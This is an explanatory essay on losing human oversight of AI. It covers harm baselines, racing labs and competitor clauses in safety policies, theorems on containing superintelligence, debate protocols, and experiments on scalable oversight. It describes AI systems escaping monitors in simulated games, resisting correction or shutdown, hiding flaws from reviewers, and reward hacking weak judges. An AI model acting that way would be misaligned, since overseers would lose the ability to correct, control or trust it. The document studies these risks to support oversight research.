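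Even a formal definition of harm requires someone to choose a default for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, offers such a definition for autonomous systems. According to causaLens, where Chockler works, the definition requires the system to have actually caused the outcome, then compares that outcome with the default, which is the lowest level of utility that doesn't count as harm.

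Immerman gives the most practical advice on choosing a baseline. He argues that a good baseline should hold external factors constant, as a medical trial does by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. It should replace the event with something neutral, not with another attack. It should also keep harm separate from obligation, since a parent who throws a stone at a dog to protect a toddler harms the dog and is right to do so. (A city that hands its ambulance dispatch to AI during a flood could likewise be right to do so and still lose control.) These lessons lead him to the *worse than nothing* account, which says that an action harms someone if they fare worse than they would have if the agent had done nothing to them. On this account, the coach harms the philosopher, who would have been fine if the coach had left him alone.

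### Two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B have each built a system that will end people's effective oversight of AI as soon as anyone deploys it. Both deploy on the same morning. Let *C* be 1 if people keep effective oversight and 0 if they lose it:

*C*(neither deploys) = 1

*C*(only A) = *C*(only B) = *C*(both) = 0

If we remove A's deployment, B's still ends oversight, so A's effect is *C*(only B) − *C*(both) = 0. B's effect is also 0. People have lost oversight, but under the single-event rule, neither deployment took it from them. This is *overdetermination*, in which each of several causes was enough to produce the result. Hanna gives the example of two people who shoot a victim at the same instant, when either shot alone would have been fatal.

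In practice, competitors rarely deploy at the same time. If A deploys in March and B would have deployed in June, A's deployment takes away three months of oversight that people might have used to improve their tools or to stop B. The single-event answer is then more than zero, though it may still seem much too small.

Neil Feit's account of *plural harm* does better. He proposes that a group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of them happened. Here the group is both deployments, and together they cause a loss of *C*(neither) − *C*(both) = 1. Requiring the smallest group excludes irrelevant events, such as a third laboratory launching a photo app that morning. Hanna finds Feit's account attractive and uses it to say that each member of such a group is harmful in one respect, even if it isn't harmful overall.

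If A deploys first and B then cancels its launch, the group is A's deployment and B's preparations. This case is less clear because B never deploys, but B did build and prepare its system. People would have kept oversight if A had not deployed and B had not prepared, but removing only one of these would not have been enough.

All this assumes that A would have deployed regardless of B. If A deployed only because it knew B was about to, then without B's preparations A would have waited and people would have kept oversight. Even the single-event rule then assigns the whole loss to B's preparations. If B was also racing only because of A, the rule assigns the whole loss to A's preparations as well. A race may therefore be less overdetermined than it looks when the competitors are reacting to each other.

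The worse than nothing account doesn't help much with A's deployment taken alone, because B would have ended oversight even if A had done nothing. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, discusses a similar case where two rival gangs each order a member to kill the same politician. He admits that it may seem wrong to say that the killer didn't harm the politician, but replies that competing accounts do no better. He suggests also considering the actions together, by imagining that none of the people involved had done anything. This gives the same answer as plural harm, which is that the laboratories together ended oversight. Immerman leaves open whether each action is then harmful by itself and how to divide the harm between them.

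His account is more useful against a different excuse. If A says it would otherwise have released an even less controllable system of its own, it is in the same position as the coach. A could have released neither system, so the fact that it planned to release a worse one does not excuse it.

The advice to hold external factors constant lets each laboratory escape blame. It works well for a doctor, because a disease will progress whatever anyone thinks of it. In the race, laboratories A and B each treat the other's behavior as fixed in the same way. But the managers of either laboratory can change their minds, and a government that regulates both has no reason to treat either one's behavior as fixed.

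### The defence that a competitor would have done it anyway

Some AI developers have written a version of this defence into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But in April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

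Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that, under the new policy, pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

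Anthropic's argument has some merit. In its policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe". As with the car on the highway, doing nothing isn't always safe. If rivals really would carry on unchanged, a careful company might do more good by continuing to develop AI.

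That condition needs evidence, and a company that wants to release its product isn't the best judge of whether it is met. It is easier to check whether a rival has already released a system, as OpenAI's clause requires, than whether it soon will. Even if a rival has, a second release can matter, because people who might have managed to withdraw one dangerous system now have to withdraw two.

Companies also influence each other. GovAI notes that safety policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a company's promises can end up in laws that bind its rivals, it shouldn't treat its rivals' future behavior as fixed.

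OpenAI's conditions are sensible, but the check on overall risk has a gap. In the two-laboratory case, both laboratories would pass because neither deployment adds to the risk if we take the other as given. To close the gap, a company would have to estimate the combined effect of every developer making the same adjustment. The promise to stay more protective than a rival sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum falls whenever the least careful developer lowers its standards.

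A careful company can be right about its own effect and still contribute to the problem. Suppose company A's system is easier to control than company B's. People can reverse 30 of every 100 important decisions if everyone uses A's system, 10 if everyone uses B's, and 20 if customers split evenly between the two.

| Who releases a system | Decisions people can reverse |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70 |
| Only A | 30 |
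| Only B | 10 |
| Both | 20 |

Given that B releases its system, A's release raises the number of decisions people control from 10 to 20. Given that A releases, B's release lowers it from 30 to 20. These two effects add up to zero, yet the releases together have lowered the number by 50, from the 70 decisions people would control if neither system were released. If A can't influence B, it should compare 20 with 10 when deciding what to do. A government that could stop both releases should compare 20 with 70.

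## Whether theory rules out control of AI that exceeds its overseers

A government that compares 20 with 70 assumes that the only alternative to the two companies' systems is having neither. Someone might instead have built a third system, just as capable, that people could control much better. Some researchers argue that theory rules this out for AI more capable than its overseers. If they are right, people could have almost no control over such AI once it exists, and any loss of control happened when someone decided to build it.

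Some of their arguments describe hard constraints, but others describe only soft ones.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. Running a program can show that it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop later or run forever.

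Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this result to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether running a program *R* on an input *D* will harm people.
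2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops.
4. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore show whether *T* stops.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, which brings it within the proof.

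This is a hard constraint, but it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, since the program in step 2 could be a few lines long. If the theorem meant that people couldn't control AI, it would also mean that they couldn't control accounting software. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that we use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical safety extends to superintelligence. They may be right, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't answer that question.

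Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the strategy has to allow every harmless action. An operator who never switches the machine on prevents all the harm it could do but does not contain it in this sense.

Rice's theorem, a more general result, covers every non-trivial property of what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies it to alignment and concludes that nothing can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. It also notes that the theorem doesn't cover the structure of a program, such as whether it has at most 100 states, which is a useful exception because structure can guarantee behaviour. For example, a program that contains no instruction for opening a safe, and has no way of getting one, won't open the safe.

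The same work uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some systems may be safe even though nobody can prove it within a given formal framework. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result, that any checker misses some truths. It describes this as a limit AI shares with humans, which means managers have always supervised staff under it.

A problem with no general solution can still have many solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No method identifies all of them. In 2016, about 40 programs with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration called bbchallenge settled all the remaining five-state cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

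### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code which of them may run. One rule is that a program must never open the safe. The gatekeeper can catch every program that breaks this rule by watching programs run, but no set of rules backed by checkable evidence lets the gatekeeper approve every program that obeys it.

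One of his example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that isn't a proof, so the gatekeeper can't clear the program.

A time limit makes it possible to check every program, but the check can take nearly as long as the limit itself. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can find out whether one opens the safe by running it in a sealed environment for that hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper who is always right can be much faster in the worst case. Someone could write a program that computes the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then does the opposite, so any verdict that arrives before the hour is up is wrong. Real computers have finite memory,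 which makes their behaviour predictable in principle, but a memory of *m* bits has 2*ᵐ* possible states, or about 10⁹⁰ for only 300 bits.

The gatekeeper doesn't need to judge every program, however. Let *O* be the programs it is obliged to allow, *P* all the programs that are in fact permissible, and *A* those it actually allows. It does its job if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that it allows everything it must and nothing forbidden. The benefits agency needs to run the routine program that adds up a claimant's income. It can do without an ingenious program that nobody can show to be safe. Some operating systems already work this way. They use a verifier called eBPF, which admits only those extensions it can prove safe and so turns away some harmless ones.

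Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises, using 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the longest programs for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, watching for 32 missed 0.2%, and watching for 128 missed none. Against programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that took a shortcut failed every time. Random programs are nothing like an AI system, so the percentages don't carry over. But the results suggest that the theorem matters mainly when whoever writes the program is trying to get past the check, as a highly capable AI system that wanted to escape control would be.

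### Guarantees against every failure

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that people can control highly capable AI. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems.

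If AI can be controlled in the hardest case, it can also be controlled in easier ones, but showing that control is impossible in the hardest case doesn't rule it out in the others. Yampolskiy leaves the average and easy cases for future work and thinks some kinds of control are likely to be possible in some situations.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, also argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as being able to predict everything an AI system does and ensure that it meets every safety requirement. The argument draws on five limits: incompleteness, indeterminacy, unverifiability, incomputability and incorrigibility. Like Yampolskiy, Haider is in effect using the full-control baseline. If they are right, the shortfall from full control can never be zero for very capable AI. But they don't establish how large it has to be, and a shortfall of 1 decision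 in 100 is very different from 90 in 100. The shortfall also isn't a loss compared with the past, because nobody could ever predict everything a complicated program would do.

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on two uses of the word "impossible". It can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or, as Yudkowsky says he uses it, "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. He has a good case that nobody can guarantee perfect control of every possible AI system, which would be a hard constraint. The claim that people will fail badly with the systems they actually build is about likelihood. His refusal to accept partial safety is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which a mathematical proof can't settle.

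The lack of a proof that control is possible is weaker evidence against it than Yampolskiy suggests, because engineers have often built things before anyone proved they could. Yudkowsky's example of a rash claim of impossibility is that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine, which a single working aeroplane refutes.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety offers a different reason to expect overseers to fail. A regulator, which could be a thermostat or a person, tries to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, and for this it needs enough different responses. Suppose that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then

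number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

An operator with 4 responses to 12 kinds of fault will end up with at least 3 different outcomes, and needs 12 responses to get the same outcome every time. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects this limit, the law of requisite variety, with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

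Applied to AI, the argument is that a very capable system has far more possible actions than its human overseers have responses, so they can't keep the results within the range they want. The law is a matter of counting and is a hard constraint wherever its condition holds. But the condition often fails, because one response can deal with many disturbances if it takes them all to the same acceptable outcome. For example, switching off an oven has much the same result whether the cake was burning, the fat was smoking or the thermostat had broken.

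People can also change both numbers by limiting what the AI system can do, which reduces the disturbances, and by using automated tools to add responses. Chin and colleagues include time and reach in requisite variety, because a regulator with plenty of power may still react too late or be unable to act in the right place. For example, an off switch can't prevent damage that happens before the operator learns of the problem. So human limits matter, but the law doesn't determine how much people could do with better tools and a more restricted system.

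A 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby makes a related claim, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If so, people might have to understand an AI system thoroughly to control it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports criticism that the 1970 paper defined "model" and "good" too loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the claim. Control theorists have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, but it concerns perfect regulation. A simple thermostat can keep a room warm enough without a model of the weather.

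### Conflict and speed

Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not have meaningful control over superintelligence. The first is that control is inherently adversarial, and people would lose a conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are, whatever constraints it started with. The second is that even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and in ways too complex for people to control it meaningfully. The third is that companies and countries racing one another will neglect control measures that might have worked.

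The argument from conflict assumes that the system resists control. Writers such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that most goals give a system a reason to resist, since it is less likely to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or changes that goal. But the version in *The Veto Variable* doesn't apply to a system that treats a correction as evidence of its own mistake. The assumption that systems will resist is therefore a claim about likelihood, and how often training produces such systems is an empirical question.

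"Whatever constraints it started with" is also too strong. A beginner at chess can't lose to a grandmaster who has only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. But an AI's overseers may not know all the moves available to it. For example, a computer they believe is isolated may have a connection they forgot about.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a more hopeful result. In their model, an AI agent proposes actions and at each step chooses whether to carry on or ask for review, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks while the human is overseeing. They assume that asking is burdensome, and that whenever either player gains by changing its own behaviour, a single shared score rises by the same amount. Under these assumptions, they show that if the agent gains by acting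 more independently, the human cannot be worse off as a result.

Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as a specification for designers to meet. When the conditions hold, control isn't adversarial, contrary to the claim that it always is. But the human in the model can't intervene unless the agent asks, so control depends entirely on the agent having the right incentives. A designer can set the rewards used in training, but can't be sure that the trained agent's goals will match them.

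Speed is a separate problem, and Clark finds Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive quite persuasive. If an AI system ran fifty times faster than its overseers, ten minutes of a reviewer's thought would be like more than eight hours for the system. People can't read fifty times faster, and that limit is fairly hard, but designers can choose whether the system keeps acting while people read. A bank can hold a large transfer until someone approves it, however quickly its computers could send it. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the speed argument partly depends on the argument about races, which concerns soft constraints.

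Complexity is harder to deal with, because extra time doesn't help someone who could never follow the reasoning. Aguirre concludes that control of superintelligence is "essentially unattainable", but this too is a claim about likelihood, because he concedes that there might be a technical path to control. On that path, developers would build formally verified systems with extreme care and make them more capable gradually, which would require reversing most current priorities.

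### Judging an argument one could not have made

People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand is tedious, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 gives the right number. Many claims about AI are harder to check. An adviser can show that a plan is flawed by pointing to a flaw, but has no similarly simple way to show that it has none.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for humans to oversee AI more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. If one says a plan is sound, the other has an incentive to point out any flaws.

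"AI safety via debate" proves that if two AI debaters both play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, the usual standard for a practical calculation. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with similarly limited memory, however long it took. Without debaters, the judge can settle only questions in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. With one adviser supplying a proof to check, the judge can settle those in NP. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than either P or NP.

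The proof works by turning the question into a game. Any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as whether a statement of this form is true:

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ ∀*x*₄ … *φ*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*).

The question is whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, with *φ* true at the end. The debater who answers yes chooses *x*₁, *x*₃ and the other odd moves, and the opponent chooses the even ones. The judge only has to check *φ* for the moves the debaters made, which is quick. If the answer is yes, the first debater can win whatever the opponent does, and if it is no, the opponent can win whatever the first debater does. A game with 20 turns and 10 options at each can be played in 10²⁰ ways, but the judge checks only one.

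The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The debaters play optimally, although finding the best moves may be far beyond any real computer.
- They really compete, and don't cooperate to fool the judge.
- The judge never makes a mistake in the final check.
- The question is precise enough to become a game of this kind.

The first assumption has caused the most trouble. A dishonest debater might break a false claim into a thousand plausible steps. The honest debater can tell that one step must be wrong, but might need an impossible amount of computation to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) gives new debate rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The result requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny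 changes in how probable each step is.

These results show that a weaker mind can sometimes judge a stronger one. Whether people can judge real AI systems this way depends on how closely the assumptions hold. A question like "Should we approve this drug?" is very different from a logical formula, and human judges get tired and favor confident speakers.

### Proofs about software and proofs about AI

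Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed it as a way of containing superintelligence because it worked only for "highly restricted classes of programs" and inputs. By then, engineers had verified a whole operating system kernel, seL4, but the work took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, which reduces the human effort required.

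The halting problem doesn't rule out such proofs, because each one is about a single program. If an AI system can't prove that a program is safe, a programmer can rewrite the program until the system can. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system's reasoning. Somebody still has to read the statement that was proved and decide whether it is the right one. A proof might, for instance, rule out memory errors but not password leaks.

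Proving that a learned system does what people want is much harder. People would have to define what they want mathematically. They can do this for memory errors, but nobody has a formula for a fair decision about someone's benefits. The system's behaviour also comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training rather than from a programmer's instructions. A proof about the code could show that the computer multiplies those numbers correctly without showing whether the answers are any good.

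Even when the property to prove is precise, proving it may take too much computation. Großmann (2026) collects results on this problem in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every network as networks grow. Verification is much harder, EXPSPACE-complete, for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Monitoring a system in use also has limits, since Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann concludes that general guarantees of alignment are infeasible, but acknowledges that the verification results describe the worst case and that developers may be able to solve narrow problems under restricted conditions.

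Proofs can still be useful for the software around a learned system. The benefits agency could prove that the ordinary software that sends out payments never cuts off anybody's income without a caseworker's approval. The proof would hold however clever the AI was, as long as the hardware worked and the AI had no other route to the payments. But it wouldn't stop the AI from persuading the caseworker to approve a bad decision.

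### What theory leaves feasible

*Controlling an existing system.* Once a system is past the oversight threshold, people can't reliably judge what it does, and the theorems on verification suggest that they may never get a full proof of its safety. They can still restrict it by allowing only actions whose safety doesn't depend on the system's good judgement, requiring approval for the rest, and verifying the software that enforces these limits. No theorem rules this out, but the more tightly they restrict the system, the less useful it is. If the system is also trying to escape, they have to worry about worst cases that random programs almost never produce.

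*Building an equally capable but controllable system.* These arguments don't settle whether anyone can build such a system. A theorem about all possible programs doesn't rule out checking a program designed to be checked. If debate works with human judges, it would let people reliably judge systems that they otherwise couldn't. Building a controllable system of equal capability therefore seems to pass the binary test of feasibility, which requires only some chance of success. The scalar test requires an estimate of that chance under the best available plan, and theory doesn't supply one. In the agency's case, the committee can't determine from theory whether a system designed for inspection would have let staff reverse 50 decisions out of 100, or only 20.

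*Staying below the threshold.* No mathematical result prevents people from choosing not to build AI that exceeds its overseers. The obstacles are competition and the difficulty of getting many companies and governments to agree, which are soft constraints. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, no general test can determine whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not know when they had built one. But people don't need a test that works on every conceivable machine. They could test each new system before making a more capable one, and stop some way short of the point where they expect their own judgement to fail.

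## What experiments show about overseeing stronger AI

Theory doesn't predict how likely people are to succeed at overseeing AI more capable than they are, so any estimate has to come from experiments. Nobody can yet run the ideal experiment, in which people oversee AI that is better than them at everything. Researchers instead have weaker AI models oversee stronger ones, or ask people to judge arguments about subjects they don't know well.

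### Four games between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it:

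- In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and the overseer is the judge.
- In *Mafia*, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In *code review*, the opponent hides a flaw in a program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one.
- In *simulated escape*, the opponent plays an AI trying to get out of a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitoring system. A third model narrates and decides after five simulated months whether the AI escaped.

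Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*opponent's rating* − *overseer's rating*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9.1%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In debate and simulated escape, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia they were better at both, with overseers improving faster. In code review, opponents gained much more from general ability than overseers did, because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked at all. Working flaws written by stronger models were no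 more likely to get past the overseer than those written by weaker ones.

They used these results to estimate the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a model stronger still. With the best number of steps, and a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
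|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games, mostly because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right 50% of the time by guessing. A player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

The weakest and strongest models they used were also only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue beyond the differences in ability tested in the games.

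### When extra steps help

It may seem obvious that several small steps are safer than one large one. But every step has to succeed, so each extra step is also another chance to fail. Let *g* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and *d* the gap between their ratings in the game, which Engels and colleagues call the domain gap. If one point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of rating, the chance that *n* equal steps all succeed is

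*P*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *g* + *g*/*n*)/400))ⁿ.

Suppose the general gap is 400.

| Number of steps | Domain gap of 400 | Domain gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

With a domain gap of 400, a single overseer is 400 points behind its opponent and has a 9.1% chance of winning. Splitting the task into two steps leaves each overseer only 200 points behind and raises the chance of winning each step to 24.0%, but the overseers must win both steps, so the overall chance falls to 5.8%. With a domain gap of 0, a single overseer is level with its opponent and has a 50% chance of winning. Splitting the task then puts each overseer 200 points ahead, with a 76.0% chance of winning each step and a 57.7% chance of winning both.

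The columns differ because of the task's initial bias, meaning which side has the advantage when both have the same general ability. In the first column neither side has an advantage, so an overseer facing a slightly stronger opponent wins less than half the time, however small the step, and the chance of winning every step soon becomes very small. In the second column the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability. One big step uses up all of this advantage, while two smaller steps each leave half of it. With four steps, the extra chances to fail cancel most of the benefit of taking smaller steps.

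Nesting therefore uses an advantage overseers already have, for instance because an answer is easier to check than to find. When the task favours the opponent, Engels and colleagues find that a single step appears best, although its chance of success may be very low.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model is trustworthy once its overseer has won. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at one step could affect the next. For instance, if the second model in a chain had a fault that its overseer missed, it might pass it on.

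### What the games leave out

The opponents in these games misbehaved because they were instructed to, so the 9.4% for simulated escape is an estimate of how often oversight works against a system that is trying to escape. To estimate the probability of losing control, we would also need to know how likely a real system is to try and whether it could succeed, since escaping is much harder than role-playing an escape.

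The games are artificial in other ways. People would often have spotted the flaws in the code-review game, and problems in real software span many files. Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like, which is not quite the same as ability. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, so all the models are much weaker than today's. Better models might change the slopes as well as the ratings.

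Perhaps the most important limitation is that AI models stood in for people. A weak model and a person may both know less than a strong model but make different mistakes.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 participants about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, for example about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one of the statements, and chose again. Others heard from a single AI adviser arguing for one statement, which could be the false one.

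Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. Combining several people's answers after they had read the debate, with more weight given to confident answers, produced the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are encouraging, but 57.6% is a low score on a question with two possible answers. The debate group also started below the 50% that guessing would produce, so some of its improvement could have come from people guessing again. Another group improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, but did not improve further after discussing the question together. The increase from reading makes chance a less likely explanation, though it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

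People had some idea of when they were right. Among those who read a debate, including the discussion groups, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers reached that level of confidence. An organisation could act only on the confident judgments if it could delay most of its decisions.

AI judges behaved differently. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. The models probably knew many of the answers from training, so they had less to gain than people did. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the percentages from Engels and colleagues' games as estimates for human overseers, who might do better or worse.

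GPT-5.2 was also more accurate without a debate than people were with one. This matters for what we want from oversight, which can work in three increasingly demanding ways according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026): a person can take over when the AI fails, a person can catch the AI's errors, or the two can do better together than either would alone. People would have gotten more correct answers to Carro and colleagues' questions by asking GPT-5.2 directly, but relying on it makes sense only if it answers honestly, and people need oversight to find that out.

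Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple. Its difficulty came from unfamiliar facts, not long chains of reasoning, and no outside experts checked the statements. Their experiment shows little about whether people could judge a plan that takes a specialist weeks to understand.

### Training a model under a weaker judge

Oversight also affects what a model learns, because developers often use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them instead of getting better at the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

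In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. They used the correct answers only for measurement. Under ordinary training, the judge soon rated solutions more favorably even as they became less accurate. The researchers then added a critic, which argued against each solution and earned more reward when the judge rejected it. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

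The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The increase is modest, and Kenton and colleagues say it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. On real tasks with no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

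An even weaker judge failed sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this, so a better procedure may sometimes compensate for a less capable overseer. But the procedure needed careful balancing. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time, and Kenton and colleagues think a failure of this kind is likely by default. The limits that prevented it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well on questions that lack the definite answers these mathematics problems had.

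The critic's quality probably matters a great deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its results are consistent with this. For AI far more capable than people, the critic would also have to be an AI that people couldn't fully check, so people would be relying on its incentive to expose the other system's mistakes.

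### The oversight gap in AI research

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the amount of this work may overwhelm human reviewers before its difficulty does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

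Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the *oversight gap* as

oversight needed − oversight achieved.

They separate both quantities from *oversight capacity*, which is the oversight an organisation has the understanding and resources to carry out. Suppose 80 of the benefits agency's 100 daily decisions need a human check, staff can check 70, and they actually check 40. The oversight gap is 40 decisions. Staff could check 30 of these with their existing capacity, so those 30 are a loss against the feasible counterfactual. Closing the remaining gap of 10 would require more capacity or fewer decisions that need checking.

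Automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and AI systems leave detailed logs of their work. Companies can also monitor an AI agent continuously, which few employees would accept. But AI systems produce more for people to check, and companies may employ fewer people to check it. Researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice mistakes. Faster progress would also make each decision more consequential.

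Chan and colleagues recommend tracking quantities such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, and which errors got past review. They track changes in the amount of oversight needed rather than set an absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for it. This is sensible, but it can hide a gap between needed and actual oversight that was already too large when measurement began.

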